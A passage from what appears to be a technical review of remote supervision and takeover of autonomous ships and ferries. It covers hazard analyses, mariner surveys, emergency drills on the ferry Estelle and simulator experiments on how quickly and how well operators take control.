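The number of scenarios in a category doesn't measure how dangerous it is. One unsafe control action, blocking a legitimate command, appears under both navigation and cybersecurity, so its two loss scenarios are counted twice. Ten of the 92 scenarios fall under human interaction and 20 under propulsion, but this doesn't mean that propulsion causes twice as many accidents. A more detailed diagram of the remote operations centre would have produced more human interaction scenarios.

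Some of the links between hazards and losses are also questionable. The analysis connects a misunderstanding by the remote operator with minor accidents and delays but not with major accidents, although a misunderstanding in the head-on meeting could sink a ship. The two researchers say the method is weak on "unknown unknowns" because it can only cover the structure, hazards and losses that analysts put into it.

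### Why an operator might act late

STPA can identify a late command as dangerous, but it gives little insight into why a competent person would issue it late. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* (2026), therefore combined it with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts the causes of human error into four levels. These are the unsafe act itself, the conditions that made it likely, the quality of supervision and the decisions of the organisation.

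They trace one example through all four. An operator gives a collision-avoidance command too late. The immediate error is a lapse in decision-making. Her situation awareness is poor because the screen is cluttered and shows more information than she can absorb. Her supervisors have not trained her enough in a simulator and are not monitoring her workload. These problems stem from a company policy that puts throughput ahead of centre design and fatigue management.

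In the timing condition, this operator would appear only as someone who took eight minutes instead of seven. The four levels suggest different remedies, from a simpler screen to fewer ships per shift, whereas an inquiry that stopped at the lapse would probably recommend more training. But the example was constructed, not taken from an accident, and an equally plausible chain could start with a slow satellite link and involve no failing by the operator. The scheme gives investigators a useful list of places to look, but they cannot use it to determine which cause was at work.

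Five experts supported the analysis: four academics and a former ship's officer who now works on integrating such systems. The study identified 27 unsafe control actions, 13 by operators and 14 by the ship's systems, along with 42 causal factors. In many of the operator-side factors, the screen omits information, shows it wrongly or shows it late, or the centre's instructions arrive after a delay. An operator can then take the wrong action even though she responds correctly to what she sees.

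The ships in the case study have a small crew on board, and one safety requirement is that they are never left unmanned. The results therefore apply most directly to a centre that shares control with people at the scene. They apply less well to the uncrewed container ship, where nobody on board can notice that the shore centre's information is out of date.

Zhang and colleagues identify three factors that appear in the most causal chains behind high-risk unsafe actions: an operator in poor physical or mental condition, unclear division of tasks, and physical failure of or damage to the operator's interface. These counts don't show which factors cause the most accidents. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot estimate how likely any failure is, and they recommend adding operational data and simulations.

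### EMSA's fault tree for a failed collision avoidance

A fault tree begins with one unwanted event and works down through its possible causes. Analysts join causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all of them must occur together. If they know how likely the lowest-level causes are and how far these depend on one another, they can calculate the probability of the unwanted event.

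The report for EMSA contains such a tree, whose top event is a remotely supervised ship failing to avoid a collision. Øie and colleagues imagined three identical container ships, each 80 metres long and with no qualified seafarers on board, on the fifty-mile crossing between Gothenburg, Sweden, and Frederikshavn, Denmark. A bridge operator and an engine operator in Gothenburg supervise all three. Specialists from DNV GL, EMSA, the Norwegian maritime authorities and the shipping industry discussed the case at a two-day workshop in October 2019. The tree includes 45 of the 50 entries in their hazard log.

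Four of its five branches follow the steps of avoiding a collision: detecting an object, analysing the situation, planning a manoeuvre and carrying it out. Each step depends on the one before. In every branch the ship's system can fail, and the operator can then either miss the failure or notice it but be unable to correct it. The fifth branch is the loss of the centre's ability to supervise, which removes the operator's contribution to all four steps at once.

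The report emphasises failures that raise no alert. For example, a system that mistakes a fishing vessel for a cargo ship will also mispredict how it will move. The ships in the study cannot always detect that their performance has degraded, and they carry on until an operator interrupts them. To catch such an error, an operator would have to watch every ship constantly, which the report describes as infeasible with two operators and three ships.

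Even with an alert, the operator may face an unreasonable task. On a conventional ship, a captain who comes to the bridge can ask the officer on watch what has happened. A remote operator has only the current data and any recordings and logs the designers have provided. The task is hardest when the ship detects and analyses everything correctly but then fails to carry out the manoeuvre. The ships are already close, and the operator has to identify the traffic, work out what each vessel intends, plan a manoeuvre and execute it. The later in the sequence the automation fails, the less time she has and the longer the takeover takes.

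A mechanical fault can also leave her unable to help. If the automation can't turn the ship because the steering has jammed, she won't be able to turn it either. The report therefore sensibly suggests a separate emergency steering system that the automation could use too.

### The branch for an empty centre

Supervision may fail because power is lost ashore or on the ship, the communication link breaks, software freezes or sensor data is missing. It may also fail because the bridge operator leaves her desk to have lunch, or because she is suddenly ill or bored. The engine operator may be away too, or may be present but has not been told to watch the bridge desk. An event such as a fire may also force both of them out of the building.

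Øie and colleagues consider an evacuation the most serious type of staff absence, because control of every ship is lost unless there is a backup station elsewhere. But they think an evacuation is improbable and ordinary absences are far more likely. This ranking is plausible, but it is a judgement unsupported by figures. It also doesn't establish which contributes more to the overall risk, since a rare event that affects three ships for hours may matter more than a frequent one that affects them for ten minutes.

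Without supervision, the remaining safeguard is the ship's ability to solve the problem itself or enter a fallback state, which the report calls a minimum risk condition. But the study doesn't assume that its ships can always enter this state without an operator's help. If a ship needs that help, the two safeguards aren't independent, because the fire that ends supervision may also leave the ship unable to enter the fallback state.

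The report proposes several ways to break this dependence. The whole fleet should enter a fallback state if the centre becomes unavailable, such as in a blackout. A backup workstation elsewhere, or a portable device, should allow essential control of the ships. An emergency button in the centre could also send all of them into a fallback state. The button is the weakest of these measures because someone has to press it before leaving and the link has to carry the command. Automatic entry requires neither, provided that the ship can detect that nobody is in the centre.

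Øie and colleagues gave no event in the tree a probability because valid data were not available and they did not consider expert judgement a reliable enough substitute. They also stopped breaking down causes where the events became too closely correlated to present as separate yes-or-no events.

This restraint is justified because invented numbers could have been badly misleading. Suppose a centre has a main power supply, a secondary supply and a battery, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. Multiplying the three gives a one in a million chance that all fail together. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flooded basement disables all three, the true figure is about a thousand times higher. A fault tree can include the flood as a separate event, but only if somebody at the workshop thinks of it.

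### Replaying past accidents without a crew

In *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation safety* (2017), Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala carried out a what-if study of past ship accidents. They asked whether each accident would have been more or less likely without a crew on board, and whether its consequences would have been different.

These questions are worth separating because a crew can affect the answers in opposite directions. A tired officer may cause a grounding, but a crew may also put out a fire that would otherwise destroy the ship. In the near-grounding of *Viking Sky*, removing the crew would not obviously have prevented the loss of power, which, according to early accounts, began with the automation. It could well have changed the outcome, because engineers on board restored the power. However, an uncrewed cargo ship in the same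 position would not have put any passengers at risk.

A what-if study has the advantage that its accidents include combinations of weather, machinery and human behaviour that workshop participants might never imagine. Its results still depend on judgement, because the analyst has to decide what the uncrewed ship would have been like. For example, an uncrewed *Viking Sky* would probably go aground unless a centre could restart its generators remotely, in which case it might survive.

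The choice of cases also introduces a bias. Accident files contain many events that crews caused or failed to prevent, but far fewer in which an officer corrected a small problem before it caused harm, because uneventful voyages are not investigated. Counting the accidents that removing the crew would prevent, but not the new ones it would cause, makes uncrewed ships look safer than they are. The missing cases also affect estimates of the remote operator, who will have to make many of these small corrections from a distance or leave them to the software.

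### Why scenarios do not give a success rate

These methods are good at finding ways a transfer can fail, and designers can use them before the ship is built. A designer who learns that a security filter might block an emergency stop can then change the filter easily. The analyses can also show that two safeguards depend on the same thing, as the operator and the fallback state did in the EMSA study.

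These analyses cannot show how often a takeover succeeds, because they don't count attempts. STPA deliberately assumes worst-case conditions to determine whether a hazard is possible. It lists each scenario once, whether it occurs on every second voyage or once in a century, and it doesn't list successful takeovers.

Researchers disagree about whether to quantify the risks. Wróbel and colleagues, in their 2019 STPA study, agree that risk values are misleading or unnecessary. They say that even their qualitative results are incomplete because they analysed an idealised ship based on public material. Zhang and colleagues treat the lack of numbers as a limitation that later work should remove. Park and Kim propose structured expert assessment to decide which risks matter most, whereas the EMSA report rejected expert estimates of probability.

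The last two positions can be reconciled. Experts may be able to judge which of two hazards a designer should deal with first, even if they cannot say that an operator will fail in 12% of cases. But a flag state that has to approve a ship needs to know whether the second figure in the reliability calculation is closer to 0.1 or to 0.6, and it cannot get that from a ranking.

Measuring an operator's chance of failure requires a record of each automation failure that gives its cause, the time budget, the time of the operator's first action, and the outcome. An operator whose true chance of failure was 0.1 would still have roughly a 5% chance of handling 29 automation failures in a row, so it takes about 29 consecutive successes to claim with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is lower than 0.1. Claiming that it is below 0.01 takes about 300. If automation failed once in every 1,000 encounters,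 even 29 failures would take some 29,000 encounters at sea.

A simulator can stage that many failures in a few days, but the experimenter chooses their causes, and the result depends on that choice. In the illustrative case above, an operator tested only on errors of interpretation with good sensor data would fail one time in ten in the simulator and six times in ten at sea.

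## Surveys, workshops and live exercises

Researchers can study takeovers before ships have recorded thousands of automation failures. They can ask captains about emergencies they have handled, or stage an emergency on a real ferry and watch who does what. These studies have few participants, but those participants know the work and often point out tasks that designers have overlooked.

### How quickly captains say they are ready

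Wróbel and colleagues treated an ordinary crewed ship as if it were autonomous. For the captain it almost is, because a junior officer runs it without him until something goes wrong, and he then has to make sense of a situation he has not been following. The researchers circulated an online questionnaire through shipping companies and seafarers' associations. It was completed by 47 men with master mariner's licences, which qualify them to command a ship. Junior officers had called 38 of them to the bridge in an emergency, on average about 11 times in a career.

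The captains estimated how long they need to reach the bridge and gain enough situation awareness to make decisions. They also reported how much time they had to avert the danger in their most recent emergency call and in their most stressful one.

| Type of call | Average time until ready | Longest answer | Average time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine calls in general | 6.1 minutes | 30 minutes | – |
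| Emergency calls in general | 2.9 minutes | 10 minutes | – |
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 minutes | – | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 minutes | – | 8.1 minutes |

Only the time for the most recent call runs until the captain took control. The others end when he was ready to decide, before his first control action, so they are shorter than a takeover time as defined here.

The average margin is about five minutes even in the most stressful cases. Wróbel and colleagues don't give medians, though, and a few very long answers may have distorted the averages. The averages also don't show how many captains were too late for their own emergency. A captain who needed ten minutes, the longest answer for an emergency, would have exceeded the average time budget for the most stressful calls by almost two minutes.

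Nine captains said they need five minutes to be ready to take over in an emergency, and eight of them had last served on container ships, which are fast. At 18 knots, such a ship covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time. The captains' years of service had practically no correlation with the times they gave. If their estimates are right, a company could not count on getting faster takeovers by hiring veterans for its remote centre.

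The captains responded about as quickly to the most stressful calls as to the most recent ones, although they had a fifth less time in the stressful ones. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that captains hurry to the bridge whatever the reason and judge the urgency once they arrive, because the caller would take too long to explain. A remote centre could improve on this by including a countdown in the alert, as in Porathe's display, so that the operator knows how urgent the problem is before she knows what it is.

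Collision avoidance was the most common reason for the most stressful calls, even though captains have long practice in it. The researchers think junior officers may have called the captains too late. Automation with a badly chosen alert threshold could also alert people too late, on every voyage.

When the researchers asked for the most frequent reasons for a call, the captains did not mention fire, but some of them then named it as the most stressful reason. A designer who asks mariners only what usually goes wrong may therefore never hear about rare emergencies that those mariners have been through.

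### Why three minutes may not hold ashore

A remote operator could be faster or slower than these captains. She is already at her desk, whereas a captain may have to get out of bed and climb to the bridge. But once there, he knows the ship, can look out of the window and feel it roll, and is responsible for only one ship. An officer on the bridge can also brief him, whereas a remote operator who takes over from automation has only its alarms and data.

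In 37 of the most stressful calls, the captains rated that officer's handover as effective 27 times, partly effective nine times and ineffective once. They rated the bridge's alarms and messages as effective only 18 times, partly effective eight times and ineffective 11 times.

The results probably apply better to another arrangement Wróbel and colleagues have in mind, in which an automated ship keeps a small crew who do not have to watch it but must come when it alerts them. Duty engineers already work this way on ships with unattended engine rooms. Even for this arrangement, the survey may overstate the margins, because captains who arrived too late and lost their ships are unlikely to have volunteered.

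### What a thousand officers worry about

A much larger study collected open answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) found twelve safety topics in the answers, according to *Here’s why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, March 2026).

Some comments on emergencies are practical questions a designer would have to answer. One officer asked who will evacuate the passengers, and another asked how the ship will handle a total power outage. A third said crews are already too small to deal with a crisis.

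Aalberg was surprised that many officers worried most about their own skills. They fear becoming mentally lazy if they just sit and rely on the technology. He compares them to drivers who are used to satellite navigation and automatic gears and suddenly have to read a map and change gear by hand. He argues that the captain of a ferry that always runs itself loses the intuition needed to manoeuvre in bad weather or evacuate hundreds of passengers quickly. Porathe expects remote operators' ship-handling skills to fade too, and operators who did not first serve at sea may never have had that intuition.

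Automation threatens some of the officers' jobs, which is a reason to give less weight to a demand such as "Do not reduce staffing", but their question about evacuating passengers still needs an answer. Probably few of them have worked with an autonomous ship, so their answers are better evidence of what crews do in emergencies than of how well automation would perform. Aalberg thinks letting seafarers try the systems could relieve some of their concerns.

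Even an attentive operator might not be able to add much. Researchers on the University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* project asked whether autonomous ships can operate as safely as crewed ones with support from an onshore monitoring centre, and in particular how operators there can detect and diagnose a hazardous deviation in time to act. It is fairly easy to see that a ship has left its planned route, but it can be hard to tell why, because autonomous ships are meant to leave it when they detect a hazard. If the container ship from the earlier examples turns off its track at night, the operator has to work out whether it is avoiding a fishing boat she cannot see or making a mistake. Waiting for clearer evidence uses up the time budget, but if she steers the ship back at once, she may undo a correct manoeuvre.

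### Working through an emergency with CRIOP

CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability analysis) is a method for checking whether a control room can handle both normal operation and emergencies. It began in the Norwegian offshore oil industry, where Norsk Hydro, Saga and Elf supported its development, and the first version appeared in 1990. The current handbook, *CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025), describes the method's two main parts. One is a set of checklists for comparing the control room with good practice on subjects such as alarms, staffing, layout, procedures and training. The other is a scenario analysis, which explores how operators would actually do the work.

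In the scenario analysis, operators, designers and managers together draw an emergency as a timeline of who does what. At each event involving the operator, they ask what information she has, how she could misunderstand it, what she would decide and whether she could carry out the decision. If an answer is unsatisfactory, they record a weak point and suggest a remedy.

In the handbook, Johnsen and colleagues also cite the airline pilots who landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds had disabled their engines. The pilots took two minutes to decide what to do, which Johnsen and colleagues call an exceptional minimum for decisions under duress. They were also highly experienced and already at the controls. The captains had 8.1 minutes on average in their most stressful calls. Three minutes to understand the situation and two to decide would leave them about three. This is still enough,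 but an operator who needs longer than the captains to understand the situation could easily use it up.

### A log in the ferry's path

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a group in Norway tried an adapted version of the scenario analysis on milliAmpere2, an experimental passenger ferry for city canals. In their scenario, a partly submerged log floats in the ferry's path. The ferry stops, holds its position and notifies the remote operator, who can switch to manual control and steer with a joystick. Twelve people, including mariners, engineers, designers and people with experience of automated road vehicles, took part in a two-hour online workshop. They found problems that an earlier hazard analysis had missed.

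Some of the problems were on the screen, where notifications appeared in a lower corner that the operator could overlook, and she might not realise which object the ferry had detected. The plan for operating the ferry had more serious gaps. It was written on the assumption that a safety operator would be on board, so it did not set out what a remote operator would be responsible for or when she would have to intervene. It also had no procedure for what happens after the ferry drops anchor, when it may be in a safe state but somebody still has to fetch the passengers.

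Anyone can confirm these gaps by reading the plan, so it doesn't matter much that only twelve people looked for them. The workshop is far weaker evidence of how an operator would behave. The participants had time to think and saw screenshots instead of a live simulation, so they may act differently in a real emergency than they said they would. No practising remote operator of such a ferry could take part, because the job did not exist yet.

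### A remote centre for MF Estelle

*MF Estelle* is an electric ferry that has carried up to 24 passengers at a time on a canal in central Stockholm since 2023. A single operator on board starts each trip, and the ferry then raises its ramp, crosses and docks by itself. The Norwegian company Torghatten operates it with automation from Zeabuz, also Norwegian. According to RISE, a Swedish research institute, the plan is to remove the operator and supervise the ferry from land. New Atlas, a technology magazine, has reported a trial in which the ferry's remote operator was 600 kilometres away.

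*Challenges and Opportunities in Remote Operations of Automated Passenger Ferries* (Park, Johnsen and colleagues, 2025) reports on a CRIOP workshop about the remote centre that *Estelle* would need. The ferry's operator described his concerns, and the participants used both the checklists and the scenario analysis. The critical scenarios included a fire on the ferry, a collision in heavy traffic and a fire in the remote centre.

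Park and colleagues recommend analysing the operator's tasks so that the centre can support them, and providing alarms and cameras that help the operator maintain situation awareness. They also want designers to plan how the centre will communicate with passengers, vessel traffic services and emergency centres. Some of their questions are very basic, such as who the remote operators will be, what they will be responsible for, and how they will manage passengers on an uncrewed ferry.

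The milliAmpere2 workshop had raised much the same questions, so one team's oversight probably doesn't explain them. But the two workshops were not fully independent, because Zeabuz worked on both ferries and grew out of NTNU, whose researchers were involved in both workshops.

### Man overboard with a remote operator

Bram, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios*, ran drills on the ferry *Estelle*. They observed and interviewed three mariners, who had to recover a life vest from the water as if it were a person. In two drills, one operator on board did all the work, with telephone support from a safety officer on land. In the third, one mariner stayed on deck while another acted as the remote operator. No remote centre existed, so the second mariner steered from the ferry's bridge with the windows covered, using camera feeds,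 a chart with laser-scanner data and the thruster controls.

The operators who worked alone had to steer from the bridge and then go out on deck to use the rescue equipment. By the time they got there, the vest had drifted away, so they had to go back and forth between the bridge and the deck. One operator used the system that automatically holds the ferry in position but forgot to cut the power before trying to reach the vest. The system restarted the thrusters, which pushed the vest away. The equipment worked normally, but the release to automation was faulty because the thrusters needed to stay off during the rescue.

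When a remote operator steered, the deckhand could stay at the rescue gate and prepare the equipment earlier. The mariners rated the approach as easier than it had been for one person. But the remote operator struggled to find the vest on the cameras, and the laser scanner did not detect it, so the deckhand began calling out its bearing and distance, which was not part of the procedure. He sometimes lost sight of the vest while preparing the equipment, and several attempts failed before they recovered it.

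The remote operator took over steering from the deckhand but relied on the deckhand to see. Bram and colleagues conclude that a remote operator leading the current rescue procedure would still need at least one person on board. One drill is not enough to show that the two-person arrangement is faster, and a life vest is a poor substitute for a person because it is harder to see and too light for the rescue sling. The drills did show that relying on a single phone could make the arrangement fragile. In one, the phone fell out of the operator's pocket and into the water during the call.

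### Man overboard, fire and loss of control in one exercise

The next exercise had no deckhand. For *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries*, Costa, Bram and colleagues (2026) staged a series of emergencies on *Estelle* as if it had no crew. One operator acted as the ferry's master, again from the covered bridge. Three members of the Stockholm Fire Department, the main rescue service for this canal, acted as rescuers, and three researchers played passengers. It was a warm autumn day with light winds, good visibility and little traffic, and the researchers had told everyone about the scenarios beforehand.

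First, a dummy in a life vest went overboard mid-crossing. The operator raised the alarm through simulated emergency channels and kept the ferry close by, while a passenger threw a lifebuoy. Fire brigade divers then recovered the dummy about 50 metres from the ferry.

The exercise then simulated a fire in the battery compartment, with smoke spreading onto the passenger deck. The fire-suppression system activated, and the operator guided the passengers onto a rescue boat. Finally, the operator lost control of the ferry, which began to drift towards a nearby object. He anchored it remotely, and the firefighters towed it and tried to manoeuvre it to the dock.

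The researchers intended the last scenario to represent a loss of connection or control, yet the ferry still received the command to drop its anchor. This is possible if only the thruster controls have failed or the anchor has a separate link. If the whole connection fails, the ferry has to anchor itself or someone on board has to release the anchor.

Costa and colleagues list several other assumptions. In the exercise, the operator could start the fire suppression remotely, and it put out the fire before the rescuers arrived. On the real ferry, nobody can start that system from land. The researchers also assumed that the operator had an accurate passenger count and could track a person in the water. They kept a complete bridge on the ferry for rescuers to use, which a ferry designed to sail without a crew might not have. The operator was actually on board, so he could feel the ferry move.

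All of these assumptions made the operator's job easier, so any difficulty he had would probably be at least as bad in a real remote centre. His successes may not carry over, and a single success is also very weak evidence of reliability. A failure is more informative because it shows that the problem can happen, though not how often.

### Which tasks needed someone at the scene

The two studies on *Estelle* together give a fairly detailed picture of what a remote operator can do without a crew.

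| Task | Remote operator | People at the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm | Did it in 2026 | Not needed |
| Steer the ferry to the casualty and keep it close | Did it in both studies | In 2025, the deckhand called out the casualty's position |
| Keep the casualty in sight | Struggled in 2025; the 2026 exercise assumed that the operator could do it | A deckhand or passenger can watch and point |
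| Throw a lifebuoy | Could not do it | A passenger did it in 2026 |
| Get the casualty out of the water | Could not do it | The deckhand did it in 2025, the fire brigade in 2026 |
| Start the fire suppression | Possible only under the assumptions of the exercise | Needed on the ferry as it is now |
| Evacuate the passengers | Gave instructions | Rescuers provided the boat |
| Stop the ferry drifting | Dropped the anchor, if the command can get through | Needed if the link is down and the ferry cannot anchor itself |
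| Bring in the disabled ferry | Could advise the rescuers | The fire brigade towed it |

The remote operator could steer, communicate and give instructions, but could not do physical tasks on the ferry unless a machine could do them. Without a crew, only the passengers can help in the first few minutes. Some may be children, injured or panicking, so the rescue cannot depend on them. Bram and colleagues suggest looking into lifebuoys that launch automatically, which would remove one of the physical tasks.

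### Waiting for the rescuers

The firefighters estimated that a rescue boat could reach *Estelle* in about 15 minutes, or in up to 45 if their units were busy. This is far too long to leave a person in the water without help. They stressed that the ferry must stay close, keep the person in sight and get a lifebuoy with a floating line into the water as soon as possible.

In a fire, going ashore may be quicker than waiting for rescuers. *Estelle* could travel the full 700 metres of canal in under four minutes at six knots, the service speed New Atlas gives. The operator in the exercise said that landing passengers is always faster and safer in city traffic, and he regarded a lifeboat as a last resort. Going ashore works only if the ferry can still move. If a battery fire disables the thrusters, the passengers have to stay on board or go into the water until help arrives, and the operator can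 only talk to them.

The operator found it difficult to talk to everyone, even with only one ferry and a few passengers. He had to watch the ferry while communicating with the rescue services and the passengers, and he complained of "too many external links" at the busiest moments. He suggested that a separate safety centre could answer general questions from passengers on many ferries. Recorded messages could also tell passengers that the operator knows about the emergency and that help is on its way.

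He found the work calmer than safety drills on board and thought the distance could help him think clearly. But he warned that an emergency could feel like a video game if the signals were too weak. His calmness is hard to interpret, since he knew what would happen and nobody was in danger.

### When firefighters become the crew

Rescuers who board an uncrewed ferry may have to do a crew's work without a crew's expertise. One firefighter said, "We are not mariners to a 100 percent," and doubted that all of his colleagues would be comfortable using a computer screen, even with instructions. The firefighters suggested a simple emergency panel with a few buttons for critical actions, identical on every autonomous ferry. The panel would have to be designed so that passengers couldn't press the buttons by accident.

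Getting on board was also awkward, because the firefighters had to jump onto a ledge to open the emergency gate. They asked for handles on the outside, rubber fenders all the way round and more than one way onto the deck. *Estelle* looks much the same at both ends, so they also wanted clear markings to show which end is the bow and which side is port.

A rescue team usually has three people, or up to eight if it needs divers. If some of them have to act as crew, the fire brigade may have to send more people. The team also needs a reliable passenger count from the remote centre, because without one the divers may not know whether anyone is still missing.

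During the exercise, the remote operator remained the master after the firefighters had boarded. They followed his instructions and became responsible for the passengers once the passengers stepped onto the rescue boat. This keeps command clear while the link works, but if the link fails, the master can no longer see the ferry or give instructions. Costa and colleagues therefore call for explicit rules on when command passes to the rescuers and what they may operate on board. The boundary between rescue and salvage is also unsettled, so a fire crew that has evacuated a drifting ferry may not know whether it is still responsible for bringing the ferry in.

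## Simulator experiments on remote takeover

The operator in the 2026 exercise on *Estelle* knew which emergencies were coming, and each one happened only once. In a simulator, researchers can put dozens of people through the same emergency and change one condition at a time, such as the number of ships or the seconds available. They can also let collisions happen. Simulators are therefore good for finding out why a takeover might fail even though the operator is competent and the link works.

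### Why a capable operator may fail

In her classic 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, so operators end up with the tasks that are hardest to automate. Between those tasks they only monitor, which people do badly. Citing earlier vigilance experiments, she argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Operators' manual skills also fade because they rarely use them. When they do have to take over, something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but theirs has declined. Better automation makes this worse because it gives them less practice.

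Researchers call part of this the out-of-the-loop problem. A person who stops controlling a system loses track of what it is doing and needs time to catch up before controlling it well.

Working through a screen may add to the problem. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* lists the loss of bodily cues among the main difficulties, along with fatigue from watching many screens and the effort of switching between vessels. Bodily cues include the lean of the hull in a turn and the sound of the engine. A screen also narrows the view. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) notes that situation awareness is also a recurrent problem outside navigation, for people who monitor machinery in places such as power plants.

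These explanations are hypotheses with different predictions. If attention is the problem, operators should respond worse after a long spell of monitoring than after a short one. If fading skill is the problem, an operator who rarely intervenes should get worse over months. If the screen is the problem, an operator should handle the same encounter worse from a remote centre than from a ship's bridge. An afternoon's experiment can test the predictions about attention and the screen, but hardly the one about fading skill.

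### A simulated ferry and 32 operators

In an NTNU experiment reported in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024), Veitch, Alsos and colleagues had 32 people supervise simulated vessels and intervene twice. The first time, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control. The second time, the participant had to notice the event and take control without being asked. The second task resembles the case of the unseen diver, in which the system never raises an alarm.

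The researchers varied five conditions.

| Condition | Settings compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Gamers or navigators | Neither group did better than the other |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, but had only minor effects on performance |
| Number of vessels | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 seconds |
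| Decision support | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, probably analysed the same experiment. The two papers share several authors, and both had 32 participants divided between gamers and navigators, so they should count as one piece of evidence. The simulated vessel had the same shape and inertia as milliAmpere2, NTNU's canal ferry. Cheng and colleagues concentrated on collisions and found that available time had the largest effect on takeover performance, followed by task complexity and whether the participant was warned beforehand. Boredom mattered only in combination with available time.

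The timing condition may explain the boredom result. An operator whose attention has drifted might need a few extra seconds to notice the alert and work out what is happening. With 60 seconds available she probably has time for this, but with 20 she may not. A centre that can't keep its operators alert could therefore partly compensate by warning them earlier.

But the experiment is a weak test of Bainbridge's claim that people can keep an effective watch for only about half an hour, because its longest monitoring period was 30 minutes. An operator on an eight-hour shift would spend most of the shift beyond that limit.

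Navigators could also have had a skill advantage over gamers that went undetected. With 16 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, which means the average navigator would have to outperform roughly five gamers in six. A smaller advantage could still matter at sea. The task also gave seamanship little chance to help, because taking a small ferry across a 100-metre canal doesn't require judging how a loaded ship will behave in a gale. The comparison didn't test whether skills fade, since that would require following the same operators over time.

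The ranking of conditions depends partly on the settings the researchers chose. They tripled the available time from 20 to 60 seconds. If they had compared three minutes with nine, time might have mattered much less, because even three minutes could have been ample for a simple encounter.

The result for several vessels is harder to dismiss, because operators in real centres may have to monitor more vessels than those in the experiment did. MUNIN planned for an operator to check each of six ships actively for five minutes and then monitor all six passively for half an hour, so each ship would have the operator's full attention for five minutes in every hour. If performance already falls with three vessels, it probably would not recover with six, although slow ships on the open ocean give operators far more time than a ferry in a canal does.

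### From trials to a probability of failure

Cheng and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely an operator is to fail, a figure that hazard analyses omit. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. In their network, arrows lead from conditions such as available time and task complexity to measures of performance in the simulator, and from those measures to two kinds of failure: failing to take over, and operating the vessel badly afterwards.

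The researchers drew an arrow from a condition to a measure only if a statistical test, analysis of variance, found a significant relationship. They then filled in the probabilities by counting. For a given combination of conditions, the probability of a result is

P(result in these conditions) = n / N

where N is the number of trials in those conditions and n is the number that had the result.

Once the network is complete, an engineer can use it to estimate the chance of failure given, for example, a short time budget and a complex task. She can also start from a failure and infer which conditions probably preceded it, as an accident investigator would.

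Small experiments give imprecise estimates of failure rates. If 32 participants are divided evenly among the four combinations of two conditions with two settings each, each combination has eight people. If four of the eight fail, the estimated failure rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 84%. One more failure would raise the estimate to 62.5%.

The rule for drawing arrows has a similar weakness. A condition without a significant effect gets no arrow, so the network treats its effect as zero. It therefore assumes that experience has no effect, although the comparison of 16 against 16 only failed to show one. The method is still worth having because new trials can update the tables. With a few hundred trials, its figures could be useful for the conditions that the simulator covers.

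### Officers on the bridge

In experiments with officers on board, the takeover is slightly different because the officer is already on the ship and often has years of watchkeeping experience. These experiments still show what experienced people do when they suddenly receive control of a ship they have not been following.

Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Features of the time required by navigator to respond to emergency*, compared students, officers and captains in a simulator. A whiteboard hid the display until the scenario began, when participants immediately had control and had to avoid another vessel. A remote operator is in a similar position when an alert concerns a ship she has not looked at since her watch began.

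Captains took relatively long to respond because they first gathered enough information to understand the situation. Among participants who avoided a collision, students and officers responded sooner. They judged that they had too little time to understand the situation, so they acted first to gain time and distance.

The captains were the slowest to act, but takeover time alone does not measure competence, because a first action can mean different things. A student who slows down at once, perhaps before he knows what the other ship is doing, has a shorter takeover time than a captain who waits and then makes the right turn. Slowing down early is sensible when it is safe in nearly every version of the situation, but waiting makes more sense when a wrong move could make things worse.

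A Norwegian team tested a different skill, knowing when to leave the automation alone. On a simulated bridge, seven deck officers supervised an 80-metre container ship in a fjord, each facing eight encounters taken from real ferry traffic. In each encounter, the officer came to the bridge, saw the automation's planned manoeuvre as waypoints on a chart, and had one to two minutes before it began. Some plans were good and others were dangerous or poor. Three experts had independently assessed whether each encounter required intervention.

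Intervention was required in half of the 56 runs. The officers did well in simple encounters, but their judgement became less reliable as the traffic got more complicated. They also differed greatly in how often they intervened. One officer intervened in seven of his eight encounters, including all four that required it. Another intervened only twice, so he must have missed at least two encounters that required it.

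In the worst encounter, five of the seven officers took control even though the automation's plan was acceptable. Two of them brought the ship dangerously close to another vessel. In interviews afterwards, neither knew this had happened, and both thought they had handled the situation adequately. A remote centre that relied on its operators' own reports would have recorded both takeovers as successes.

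Some of the unnecessary interventions were less worrying, because several officers agreed with the planned manoeuvre and took control only to carry it out sooner. A button that makes the automation begin its manoeuvre immediately would let officers avoid the delay without taking over.

The team asked the officers how well they had understood the automation's reasoning, and found no clear connection between their answers and how often they made the right decision. With only seven officers, the experiment could have missed a real connection. Still, it gives designers a reason not to accept operators' claims that they understand the automation as proof that a display works.

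### Acting quickly and acting well

Car researchers have run far more takeover experiments than maritime researchers have. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, selected 100 articles about cars that drive themselves but ask the person inside to take over when they reach their limits. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually a steering wheel turn of more than two degrees or a brake pedal movement of more than 10%. This report uses the same definition.

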